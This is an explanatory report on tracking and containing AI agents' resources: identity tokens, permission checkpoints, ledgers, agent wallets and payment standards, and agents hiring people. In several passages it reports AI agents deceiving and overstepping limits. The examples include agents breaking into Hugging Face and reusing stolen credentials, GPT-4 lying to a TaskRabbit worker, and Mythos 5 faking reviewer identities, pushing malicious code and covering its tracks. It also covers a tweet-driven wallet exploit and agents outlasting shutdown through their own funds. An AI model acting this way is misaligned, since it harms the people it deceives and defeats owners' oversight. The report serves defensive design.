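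Another gap is that the nightly job starts a fresh instance each night. Each instance would get a new ID, so a month of orders would seem to come from thirty unrelated buyers unless the harness linked the IDs. Chan and colleagues recognise that a user can avoid a link by copying one instance's text into another. The job's saved notes carry text between instances in much the same way, though nobody is trying to hide anything.

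Even a perfect set of IDs would leave out most of what the owner wants to track, because none of the three suggested attributes covers accounts, keys or money. The 2025 proposal comes closer by adding *identity binding*, which ties an agent to a person or company, and *certification*, where somebody vouches for facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use.

A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite evidence that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

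### Signing each handover

An agent that uses its owner's login leaves a misleading record. If the shop agent orders candles from the wholesaler this way at 3 a.m., the wholesaler's log records that the owner placed the order. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a blog post on AI security, describes a remedy, an OAuth extension from January 2020 that lets one token identify both the person who delegated the task and the program doing it. Darinor thinks most agent software still doesn't use it.

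Two names aren't enough when the agent has sub-agents, but *capability tokens* can handle this case. A capability token is a signed statement of what a particular agent may do at a particular service, within what limits and until when. The signer uses a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since.

Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, work through an example in which a traveller in Los Angeles plans a trip to Paris for two:

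1. The traveller signs a token for a coordinating agent called Atlas. It sets a budget of $5,000, lets Atlas hold seats and rooms but not pay for them, and lets Atlas delegate parts of the job.
2. Atlas signs a second token for Skyway, an agent that handles flights. This one covers only flights and has a budget of $1,500. It is tied to the first token, so the two form a chain.
3. Skyway presents its token to a booking service. The service can ask Skyway to sign a random string, which proves that Skyway is the agent named in the token.
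4. The service follows the chain back to the traveller and checks that each token allows no more than the one before it. A $1,500 token under a $5,000 one passes, but a $6,000 token would not.
5. Once the traveller approves the plan, Atlas revokes the tokens for holding seats and rooms and issues new ones that allow payment of more precise amounts.
6. The traveller can stop everything by revoking the token given to Atlas. When a service next checks Skyway's token, it finds that the permission behind it has gone and can refuse the request.

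The last step works only if the service checks whether the token has been revoked. A token that a service can validate entirely by itself is fast to use but extremely hard to revoke, because nothing prompts the service to make that check. If such a token lasts half an hour, Skyway could go on using it for up to half an hour after the traveller cancels the trip. Subramanian and Sengupta would have the service look tokens up online, and they think the short delay is usually worth it.

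Revoking the first token also doesn't undo what the agents have already done with their own tokens. If Skyway has paid for the flights, the traveller still has two tickets to Paris.

Narrowing each token doesn't cap total spending either. Atlas has four sub-agents, so giving each a $1,500 token would allow $6,000 of bookings. The scheme still needs the shared ledger that Wei and Xiong propose.

Subramanian and Sengupta would also keep the private keys in a separate module that signs on the agent's behalf. The model has no access to the keys, so nobody can trick it into revealing them. They describe a design but don't report how it performs in use. Existing standards do less. A2A, a common standard that lets agents contact each other, has a signed card that establishes who an agent claims to be. But Wei and Xiong note that the card doesn't limit the authority one agent passes to another.

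### Checking each action

A company can also put a checkpoint between its agents and everything they use, which decides whether to allow each action and records the decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a detailed version. Most existing authorisation software checks only the last caller in a chain. Tallam's checkpoint checks the whole chain, and lets the last agent take an action only if every link has an unexpired permission for it.

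Suppose the owner lets the shop agent read mail, send mail and rent servers. The agent passes its permissions to read and send mail on to the mail sorter, whose own settings allow it to read mail and change passwords. Reading mail is the only permission on all three lists, so that is all the sorter can do. If a token listed more permissions than that, Subramanian and Sengupta's service would refuse the token, while Tallam's checkpoint would ignore the extra permissions.

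The checkpoint also tracks earlier events in the session. For example, it could normally let the agent email suppliers but block those emails once the agent has opened the file of customers' addresses. It can allow, refuse, pause or change an action, reduce the agent's permissions, refer the matter to a person, or try to reverse something already done. Each decision goes into a log designed so that nobody can alter it without leaving a trace.

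Tallam built and tested the core of the software, which narrowed permissions correctly in every trial and made each decision in under ten millionths of a second. The software has not yet been fully tested with live agents. Companies are already selling products of this kind. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes an Nvidia platform that combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring.

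A checkpoint records only what passes through it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did much of their work from other companies' machines, so a checkpoint at OpenAI would have recorded at most the instructions sent to those machines, or nothing if the agents had found a way around it.

### Labelling the machines

Cloud companies let customers attach labels, called *tags*, to what they rent. The shop's owner could require every server to have a tag giving the agent that started it, the task it is for and a date after which it can be deleted. Once a week, a program would list everything in the cloud account and flag anything that has no tag, has passed its date or belongs to a task that has ended. If the forgotten server had had a tag dated 31 March, the program would have flagged it in the first week of April.

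Searching for resources without proper tags is the cheapest measure in this section, and it finds resources that nobody remembers. But a tag contains whatever its author put there, so if the template that the DN42 agent kept reapplying had included tags, every duplicate server would have looked properly labelled. A weekly search would also have been too slow to catch them. The search covers only the accounts the owner knows about, so it would miss a server in an unknown account at a second hosting company.

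The second company could help by checking its customers. Banks must verify their customers' identities under know-your-customer rules. A company that rents out computers can likewise ask for identity documents and a means of payment before it opens an account, and keep a record of them. If the shop agent tried to open an account there, it would have to produce the owner's documents, and the company might contact the owner to confirm them.

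Customer checks identify whoever opened an account, but someone or something else may be using it. OpenAI's agents took over a container that belonged to a genuine Modal customer, so checking that customer's passport would not have revealed the agents. The checks also don't cover machines that nobody rents, such as the smart ovens and television boxes in Zhou and Freeman's experiments.

### The shop agent's ledger

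The owner can combine these records into one *footprint ledger*, with a row for each item in the agent's resource footprint. An item's "parent" is the entry it came from.

| Resource | Grantor | Parent | Expiry | Who pays | Who can revoke or end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Owner | None | None | Owner | Owner; mail company |
| Cloud key | Owner | None | None | Owner's card | Owner; cloud company |
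| Wallet, $2,000 | Owner | None | When it is empty | Owner, in advance | Depends on the type of wallet |
| Price-comparing sub-agent | Shop agent | Shop agent | End of the task | Owner | Owner; shop agent; the company running its model |
| Mail-sorting sub-agent | Shop agent | Mailbox | End of the task | Owner | Owner; shop agent; the company running its model |
| Nightly job | Owner | Cloud account | None | Owner's card | Owner; cloud company |
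| Server for the nightly job | Nightly job | Nightly job | End of each run | Owner's card | Owner; cloud company |
| Server from March | Shop agent | Cloud key | None | Owner's card | Owner; cloud company |
| Freelancer's contract | Owner | None | As agreed | Owner | Owner; freelancer |

The owner can start with the entries that have no expiry date. The mailbox can reasonably stay open for years, but the cloud key, the nightly job and the server from March will keep costing money until somebody intervenes.

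The parent column shows what else to check when the owner removes a resource. If the owner closes the mailbox, the mail sorter has nothing left to sort. If the owner deletes the cloud key, the server from March loses its parent but keeps running, and the nightly job may keep running too, because it belongs to the cloud account. Each row therefore needs its own test of whether that resource has stopped.

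The agent should be able to add rows to the ledger but not delete them, or the next tidy-up could remove another server from the record. The ledger should list the names of keys, not the keys themselves, because anyone who obtained the file could use the keys to break in.

### Found, stolen and shared

A ledger of an agent's resources records what the ledger's keeper issued to the agent. If OpenAI had kept a perfect ledger for its test agents, then on 12 July, when the agents were inside Hugging Face's network, it would have listed their sandboxes and a login to the package store, but not the 14 user credentials, the workers at Hugging Face or the container at Modal, because other people had issued those to somebody else.

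OpenAI could have learned little even from the login, because its test workloads had shared one credential for the package store. A record of that credential's use can't show which of tens of thousands of agents used it, and revoking it cuts off all of them. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes sharing credentials as an old mistake that companies are now repeating with agents. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

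Accountants handle a similar weakness by comparing a firm's books with its bank statements. An owner can likewise compare the ledger with each service's own records to find anything that nobody wrote down. For instance, the package store had its own list of administrator accounts, so a nightly comparison might have caught the agents' first unauthorised accounts within a day.

The comparison works less well for things that belong to outsiders. When the shop agent used the password from the forwarded email, the supplier's log recorded what looked like an ordinary login by the supplier's staff. The owner can't see that log, and the supplier has no reason to connect the login to the shop.

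*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains why tracking an agent's resources gets harder as the agent moves beyond its owner's systems. An organisation that governs every agent can act on the whole system by itself. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each loses some of that power, and on the open internet there is no central authority. Similarly, the owner can keep a ledger of the shop's own accounts, but needs an agreement with the wholesaler to see what happens on the wholesaler's systems, and has no one to ask about a stranger's wiki. The report lists agent identity standards among the missing pieces that its recommended controls depend on.

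A credential can be designed to be less useful to an agent that finds it. NIST points to Demonstrated Proof of Possession (DPoP), a standard that requires a program to prove it holds a private key matched to its token, so a copy of the token is not enough. If the credentials in the public dataset had worked this way, the agents would have needed the matching keys too. But DPoP doesn't protect passwords, and it doesn't help if an agent takes over a machine that has both the token and the key.

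The signing key that OpenAI's agents found on 19 July was a harder problem, because it could make credentials that looked genuine. A service that only checks signatures would accept them, but it could refuse them by also looking up each credential in a list of those it has issued. This lookup adds the same delay that revocation requires.

No list of credentials, however complete, would have shown the messages on the German wiki, because writing them took no credential.

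It would help to know how many organisations can list even the credentials they have issued to agents, ideally from a survey by someone who doesn't sell software for managing them. The indirect evidence is not encouraging. The study of online tool servers that Wei and Xiong cite also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth, and found 325 flaws in how they checked who was connecting, with at least one in every server. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that, according to the official Doug Cossa, the US government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity. Without such a system, the government will struggle to list what its agents hold.

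### Standards in 2026

NIST's work on agents is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) requested comments between 5 February and 2 April on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked what information an agent's identity should include, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to trace its actions back to a person's approval. One standard they are considering, SCIM, lets an organisation create, change and remove identities across many systems, which would suit an owner whose agent has a dozen logins.

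The project is meant to lead to a practice guide, with examples NIST has built from commercial products. It focuses on agents inside companies, where the company has more control over both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves untrusted outside agents for possible later work, so the first guide will be of limited use to a company in Hugging Face's position.

NIST has published some of the groundwork. Its August post drew on comments NIST had received, and the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which apply to both people's and agents' tokens. A separate set of security controls will cover single agents and groups of agents. The consultancy IDMWORKS expects the full set between late 2026 and 2027.

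Industry groups are working on the same problem. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) reached version 1.0 in March. That month the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops widely used login standards, told NIST that the identity systems agents rely on were "still maturing". MCP and A2A now come under one foundation, which may make it easier to carry an agent's identity from its tools to other agents. NIST says work on tying a consumer agent's credentials to its user is in its early phases. A shop owner who sets up an agent this month will therefore probably have to keep the ledger by hand.

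### Who gets to see the record?

Tracking an agent everywhere it goes also tracks the person it works for. Chan and colleagues compare IDs to the cookies that track people across websites. An agent that shops, books doctors' appointments and answers mail for years would leave a detailed record of its user's life, even if the ID didn't include the user's name. Businesses could rank customers by what their agents had done, and governments could force AI companies to reveal who was behind a given ID. Someone who wanted an agent's help to expose wrongdoing at work would have good reason to worry about being identified.

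One reply is that an agent can be linked to a person without making the link public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the names and release one only when someone with authority asks, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. An ID could also show that a real person is responsible for an agent without identifying them. The wholesaler needs to know that someone will pay for the candles, but not what else the agent bought that week.

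Another reply is to ask for IDs only where the stakes justify them. Chan and colleagues single out large payments and contact with people, and they recommend limited experiments that let agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a slower rate. This protects people who want to stay anonymous, but it also allows agents without IDs to be used by people who have something to hide, or who run their own software and never ask for an ID.

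Subramanian and Sengupta would limit what each party learns. The agent that books the rental car doesn't need to know the hotel, and cryptographic methods let an agent prove one fact to a service without letting the service link that visit to earlier ones. This makes it harder to build a profile of the traveller, but it would also make it harder for two companies to discover that they are dealing with the same agent, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did when they finally connected their investigations.

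The intermediary looks like the best compromise because it keeps the link without showing it to everyone. Its value depends on who may ask and how quickly they get an answer, and Chan and colleagues leave both questions open. The moderator of the German wiki would have needed an answer sooner than a court could usually give one.

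## What changes when an agent controls money?

The footprint ledger doesn't clearly show who can cut off the shop agent's $2,000 wallet, because that depends on the type of wallet. If the owner revokes a cloud key, the agent can no longer use it to start servers. But cutting off a wallet doesn't recover money the agent has already spent, and the owner can't cut off one type of wallet at all.

### Four ways to give an agent $2,000

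The most familiar way to give an agent control of money is through a card or bank account in the owner's name. The bank keeps the record of how much money each person has, so it can block the next payment and sometimes recover an earlier one. If the agent orders 300 unwanted phone cases, the owner can dispute the charge, and the bank may take the money back from the supplier.

The other three ways use digital money on a *blockchain*, a public record of payments kept by many independent computers. Each sum sits at an address, and anyone with that address's private key can sign a payment from it. Once the network accepts the payment, there is no bank to reverse it. The money comes back only if the recipient chooses to return it in a new payment.

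A company can keep the wallet for the agent. The agent requests a payment, and the company's software gets it signed. The company can stop doing this at any time. It isn't always clear who has the key. Privy, a wallet provider, splits the keys to its users' wallets so that no one, including Privy, ever holds a complete one, and secure hardware assembles the key only for signing. Containing the agent depends less on who stores the key than on whose instructions get a payment signed.

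Another option is a wallet governed by a *smart contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract might let the agent's key spend $100 a day, at five suppliers, until the end of the month. The network's computers apply these rules, so the agent can't get around them by being persuasive. In one developer's design, Bardo Tools' *Wallet Architecture*, the money can stay in the owner's account until the agent spends it, and the agent's permission expires. If the agent uses the design's company wallet instead, someone has to move the remaining money out when the agent shuts down.

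Finally, the agent's software can hold the only key. The documentation for Base, a blockchain, warns against having an agent generate its own key through prompting. The key then appears in the agent's working text, where it can be recorded in logs or read by other software, and anyone with a copy can take everything it controls. If the only copy is in the agent's notes and somebody deletes it while tidying them, nobody can ever spend the money.

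| Arrangement | Who can stop the next payment | Who can undo the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Card or bank account | The owner, the bank or the card network | The bank, in some cases |
| Wallet kept by a company | The company, and usually the owner through the company | Only the recipient |
| Program with spending rules | The program, if the payment breaks a rule; whoever can cancel the agent's permission | Only the recipient |
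| Key that only the agent's software holds | Nobody, unless they can get at the software | Only the recipient |

Some *stablecoins*, digital coins designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency, are an exception. Circle, the company that issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, can freeze coins at a particular address, even if only an agent has the key. The owner would have to persuade Circle to do it. Ether, the main coin of the Ethereum blockchain, has no issuer that could freeze it.

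### Buying candles with a mandate

Online shops generally assume that a person has clicked "buy". AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification led by Google, replaces the click with *mandates*, signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. According to Eco, version 0.2 came out in April 2026. AP2 produces a record of approval that can go with a payment by card, bank or stablecoin, but it doesn't move the money itself.

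There are two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy these goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that it may pay for them. The owner can approve the exact basket if they are available when the agent is ready to buy. Otherwise, they can sign *open* mandates in advance, which set limits, and the agent later signs *closed* ones for a specific basket.

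Suppose the shop's owner pays by card, the candle supplier accepts AP2, and the nightly job needs to buy $150 of candles:

1. In the evening, the agent drafts two open mandates that allow one order of up to $300 from any of five suppliers before 6 a.m. The owner reads the limits on a screen that no language model controls, and signs. The mandates name the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
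2. At 2 a.m., the agent fills a basket. The supplier returns a signed copy with the items and price.
3. The agent signs two closed mandates. Each contains a *hash* of the supplier's copy, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the basket.
4. The company that stores the owner's card details checks the Payment Mandate against the owner's limits and releases a payment credential.
5. The supplier checks the Checkout Mandate in the same way and passes the credential to its payment processor, which confirms that it is for this basket.
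6. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts.

An order for $900 of phone cases would fail at step 4, even if the agent had concluded that the shop needed them. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, has to make these checks.

The weak point of an open mandate is that an agent could reuse it. An agent may not present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, so a month of nightly orders needs about thirty mandates. But this rule relies on the agent to follow it, and AP2's designers treat the agent as a potential attacker. A misbehaving agent could show the same open mandate to two suppliers, and each would see a valid approval. The company storing the card details sees both payments, so it is in the best position to refuse the second.

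If the owner later complains, the mandates and receipts can show what the owner approved and what the supplier sold. They don't determine who bears the loss, because the specification leaves dispute handling to others. The specification also doesn't define how one agent could pass a mandate to another, so the price-comparing sub-agent couldn't place the order under the main agent's mandate.

### Paying without an account

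AP2 records consent to a purchase, while another standard, x402, lets software pay for something when requesting it. The name comes from the numbered replies that web servers send, such as 404 for a missing page. Number 402 means "Payment Required", and websites hardly used it for decades. Under x402, a server sends this reply with a price, and the agent's software pays, often in a stablecoin, to get the data. Fachler points out in *x402 on Stellar* that an agent would otherwise need an API key or subscription set up in advance, or a person to enter billing details.

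Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, developed the x402 payment standard and has handed it to a foundation whose 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon's cloud business. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that this body was fully active and that x402 supports both cards and stablecoins.

It is hard to tell how much agents use x402. Genfinity (2026) took figures from x402's own dashboard in April that showed over 75 million transactions in 30 days, worth $24.24 million, or about 32 cents each. But the same article puts recent weekly transactions at 156,000, about a hundredth of what the monthly figure implies.

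An agent using x402 can buy from a seller without opening an account, so an owner trying to keep track of it has no login to find and no key to revoke. But payments on a blockchain stay public, so an owner who knows the wallet's address can list every payment from it, including those the agent left out of its notes. The list gives amounts and recipients' addresses, but not what the agent bought.

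### The wallet linked to Grok

On 4 May 2026, a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, sent 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB to an outsider. Estimates of their value range from about $150,000 to $200,000, the figure in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. The outsider had tricked Grok into issuing a transfer instruction, and Bankrbot, a trading agent run by the company Bankr, carried it out.

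xAI doesn't seem to have set up the wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr as saying that it automatically creates one for every account on the social network X that interacts with its service. Bankr's founder said the wallet had no administrator at xAI and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet. The construction test would therefore leave it out of Grok, and so would the permission test if nobody at xAI had agreed to it. By the control test it was part of the system, since a post from Grok was enough to move the money.

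It is less clear who had authority over the keys. Bankr said it didn't hold them, but according to Base's documentation, Bankr manages the private keys for agents' wallets. Privy, which supplies Bankr's wallets, describes them as "managed on behalf of the user". These statements may be compatible if Privy stores the keys and Bankr's software can request a signature. Either way, Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer, so its software could have refused. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* argues that a spending limit could have reduced or blocked the loss.

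After an attacker got into 14 of its customers' wallets later that month, Bankr did use its power to stop payments and promised to reimburse the customers in full, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. Bankr could freeze the money that was left, but reimbursing customers would not reverse the transfers already made.

In the Grok case, Bankr's founder said about 80% of the funds had come back. The remaining 20%, worth perhaps $30,000 to $40,000, was still in dispute. A group called the DRB Task Force said the recipient offered to return the 80% only after the currency's community had obtained his personal details. The blockchain recorded where the money went, but getting it back depended on identifying the recipient and putting pressure on him.

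### A program that no one can switch off

Bankr could at least have refused the transfer, but with some smart contracts, nobody can refuse anything. The developers of a smart contract can permanently give up the power to change it, after which no one, including them, can alter or remove the program.

The best-known example is Tornado Cash, a service for hiding where digital money came from. Users pay a fixed amount into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a different address, so an observer can't easily match deposits to withdrawals. In 2020, the developers gave up control of at least 20 of its smart contracts, including the pools. North Korean hackers used the service to launder stolen money. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned it, which barred Americans from dealing with it, and six users sued.

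The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the users in November 2024. The 1977 sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, reasoned that property must be ownable, and that owning something requires at least some control over it, typically including the right to keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the Tornado Cash pools. Even under the sanctions, the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money. The unchangeable code was therefore not property, so the Treasury couldn't block it.

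The Treasury argued that its rules count contracts and services as property. A lower court had agreed that the pools were contracts, comparing them to a vending machine, which is a standing offer to anyone with coins. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it, while nobody could unplug the pools, and that a contract needs a second party. He also reasoned that the pools weren't services, because a service involves human effort and the code was only a tool.

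The developers of Tornado Cash had permanently given up any way to keep others from using it. One objection is that people can own things they can't control, such as a satellite that has stopped responding, but the satellite's owner could still keep others from using it if it could be recovered.

The ruling is narrow. It interprets one law, which Congress could amend, and it binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It covers the code but not the coins that pass through it. Levin, McDonald and colleagues note in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions* that the Treasury may still be able to sanction programs that somebody can change. The court also left undecided whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction. The code's developers could still be prosecuted, and US prosecutors had charged two of them.

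No other appeals court has settled the question in this dispute. The U.S. Department of the Treasury told the trial court in its *Notice* (2025) that it had taken Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March. A Florida judge had upheld the sanctions, but in July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit set that ruling aside and ordered the case dismissed (CryptoSlate, *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*).

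An agent could use such a program to keep something running after its own shutdown. Suppose the shop agent puts its $2,000 into an unchangeable program that lets a hosting company collect $5 a month for a small server. Even if the owner deleted the agent and all its keys, the company could keep collecting for 33 years. Under the control test, the program would not be part of anyone's system. Only the server's dependence on the program, or a record of who set it up, would connect it to the shop.

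### Sellers can still refuse

The hosting company could end that arrangement on the first day by switching off the server, because no program on a blockchain can make a company provide one.

Even so, it matters whose money pays for the servers. The owner's card currently pays for the shop agent's servers, so they stop if the owner cancels the card. If the agent paid for a server at the same $2 an hour from a wallet that only it controlled, the $2,000 would last 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, even if the owner cancelled the card. An agent that earned as much as it spent could keep running for as long as someone would sell to it.

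An agent that controls money would still have to buy nearly everything it needs, including the machine it runs on, its internet connection and, if it uses a commercial model, the model itself. Even if nobody can freeze its money, any seller can turn it away, as Amazon already does with shopping agents.

But a seller can only refuse a customer it recognises. An agent can create a new blockchain address in seconds, and a seller that requires payment but no account may not notice that the same customer has returned. If one seller does refuse, the agent can try another, and Genfinity's April figures include 22,000 sellers using x402. Refusal therefore works best where few companies sell what the agent needs, as with the most capable models. It works less well for ordinary servers, especially if the agent can run a freely downloadable model on one. Moving between hosting companies would be harder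 for an agent if those companies checked their customers' identities.

An agent with its own wallet can operate independently of its owner for weeks, but it still needs companies willing to sell to it. An owner who can't access the wallet should call the hosting company first, because the company can shut down the server no matter how much money the agent has left.

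## Are the people an agent hires part of the system?

An agent with money can buy labour as well as servers. The shop agent already has a photographer, and it could pay other people from its wallet to collect parcels, make phone calls or check that a supplier's warehouse exists. Unlike a server, a person can refuse the job, and can keep working after the owner has switched the agent off.

### From a test in 2023 to a marketplace

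The best-known early case comes from a test of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, checked what the model could get done online with some money and some help. When the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out, it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and asked for help. The worker half-jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers steered parts of the test and carried out some steps for the model, so the test was better evidence that a model could mislead a worker than that it could find and manage one alone.

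Agents in 2026 have less need for people to read distorted letters, but they still can't carry a parcel. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for such jobs, opened on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. RentAHuman now claims more than 787,000 profiles on its homepage, but profiles are free to create, so this figure doesn't measure how many people have worked for an agent.

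For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through channels meant for programs rather than through the website. A person can use those channels too, but some of the listings look automated. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and another poster wanted results sent to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, where a program was presumably set up to receive them.

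Workers filled few of these jobs, though the study's figures conflict. A table gives the share filled as 0.8% of the 12,049 places on offer, while the text mentions 295 filled places, which would be 2.4%. Even using the higher figure and the lower of the study's two counts of applications, about one application in a hundred succeeded.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found that by 31 May the site had labelled 72 of 779 task listings as posted by an agent or bot and 676 as posted by humans. The 72 came from 20 display names, and requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. The labels are weak evidence in either direction, since in February the site had labelled all 99 of the program-posted listings "human". Two rival marketplaces were nearly empty.

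A WIRED reporter who offered himself for $5 an hour on RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people, earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. RentAHuman says on its page at Y Combinator, a startup investor, that it now runs live projects, including an AI-managed laundromat, but that is the company's own description. Some agents probably have hired people through the site, but so far people have mostly applied for work they didn't get, and other people often posted that work.

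### Staff who report to an agent

The jobs at Andon Market are real. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how agents behave when they run businesses, leased a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna advertised on the jobs site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. Luna sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked.

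Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. One part-time employee told Pirate Wires that there were three, and called the supervisor "a damn near non-entity". Andon Labs formally employs the workers, with guaranteed pay.

Luna also has less authority over the workers it hires than the headlines suggest. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote months earlier. Andon Labs told Luna to look up its rules and reconsider. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

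Staff at a café that Andon Labs runs in Stockholm did some of the supervising of an AI agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays the company's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

People don't always manage without the agent, however. Two visitors to Andon Market in June found Luna offline. The staff were still employed, but the employee on duty couldn't sell anything because nobody had authorised taking cash or a card. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging by email to buy two mugs, which arrived broken.

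### An invented reviewer and a real maintainer

An agent can also try to get help from people without paying them. This happened in July 2026 during security tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, and the incident led the institute to pause its riskiest tests. The task was to find protected data in a simulated network, and the institute ran it 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs.

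In the most serious run, Mythos 5 came across a real open-source software project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The project's name happened to contain a keyword from the test, and the agent concluded that the project was part of the exercise, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code. It then tried to get the change approved by emailing the maintainers under invented names and using a second account to endorse the change as a separate reviewer. Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) reproduces a diagram from the institute's technical report that shows the agent using the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

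A member of the public became suspicious of the code, ran it in an isolated environment and posted a warning. The agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A maintainer rejected the change.

Another Mythos 5 run left far more behind: 145 code repositories, four GitHub organisations and an access token on a public page. Chaos Labs reports that agents in separate runs found the token, took over the account and used a repository as a message board, much as agents had done at OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that found the token. The agents' notes to each other included instructions for reusing accounts and, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, a request to share any solutions.

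The institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Staff ended every run within an hour. GitHub then helped them remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted. The institute has found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it, and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

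The conditions were unusual. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) concluded from the published instructions that the models had found loopholes rather than broken rules. The institute can't yet say when the agent understood that the people were real. These details matter for judging how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, which we can't estimate from 122 runs of one test, but they don't change what the maintainers had to deal with.

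### Inside the boundary or outside it?

The case for counting hired people as part of the system is that they can do things the agent can't. Mehta and Deshkumar found a median price of $25 per worker, so the shop agent's $2,000 would pay for 80 errands at that price. Some errands would let the agent do much more than it could alone. Eight of the February listings asked workers to open accounts with other companies. If a hosting company refused to rent to an agent without identity documents, the agent might pay someone who had them.

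However, people aren't under the agent's control, and that can prevent harm. The maintainer's refusal stopped an attack that the institute's monitoring had not been built to catch in time, and the baristas corrected a mistake that an automated ordering system would have accepted. If the system included these people, it would include some of the best checks on it.

But people can only refuse what they understand. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that investigates someone's daily routine by splitting the job into tiny errands for different strangers. Each worker is free to refuse but has no reason to, because none of them learns the purpose. Even a suspicious worker may not know whom to ask, because a display name on a marketplace doesn't identify the principal or reveal whether an agent is involved.

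For containment, it seems safer to treat anything a stranger might do for the money the agent can spend as within the agent's reach, without relying on the stranger to object. This doesn't require restricting anyone. If the shop agent's wallet can pay only five approved suppliers, the agent can no longer pay for the 80 errands.

Shutting down an agent does not cancel the work it has hired people to do. Suppose the owner switches the agent off on Monday, and a photographer it hired has a shoot booked for Wednesday. The photographer will still turn up, take the pictures and send an invoice, even though no part of the agent is still running. To cancel the shoot, the owner has to call the photographer. An open job listing is different because it can keep collecting applicants after the agent has stopped.

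| | For containment | For shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer | Count the work the agent can request and pay for | Cancel or confirm the booking; pay for finished work |
| Marketplace worker | Count any errand the wallet can buy | Close the listing; contact anyone already at work |
| Andon Market employee | Count what the employee can do in the shop on Luna's instructions | Put a person in charge, with authority to take payments |
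| Software maintainer | Count as someone the agent can try to persuade | Warn about messages already sent |
| Invented reviewer | Count as one of the agent's own accounts | Close the account |

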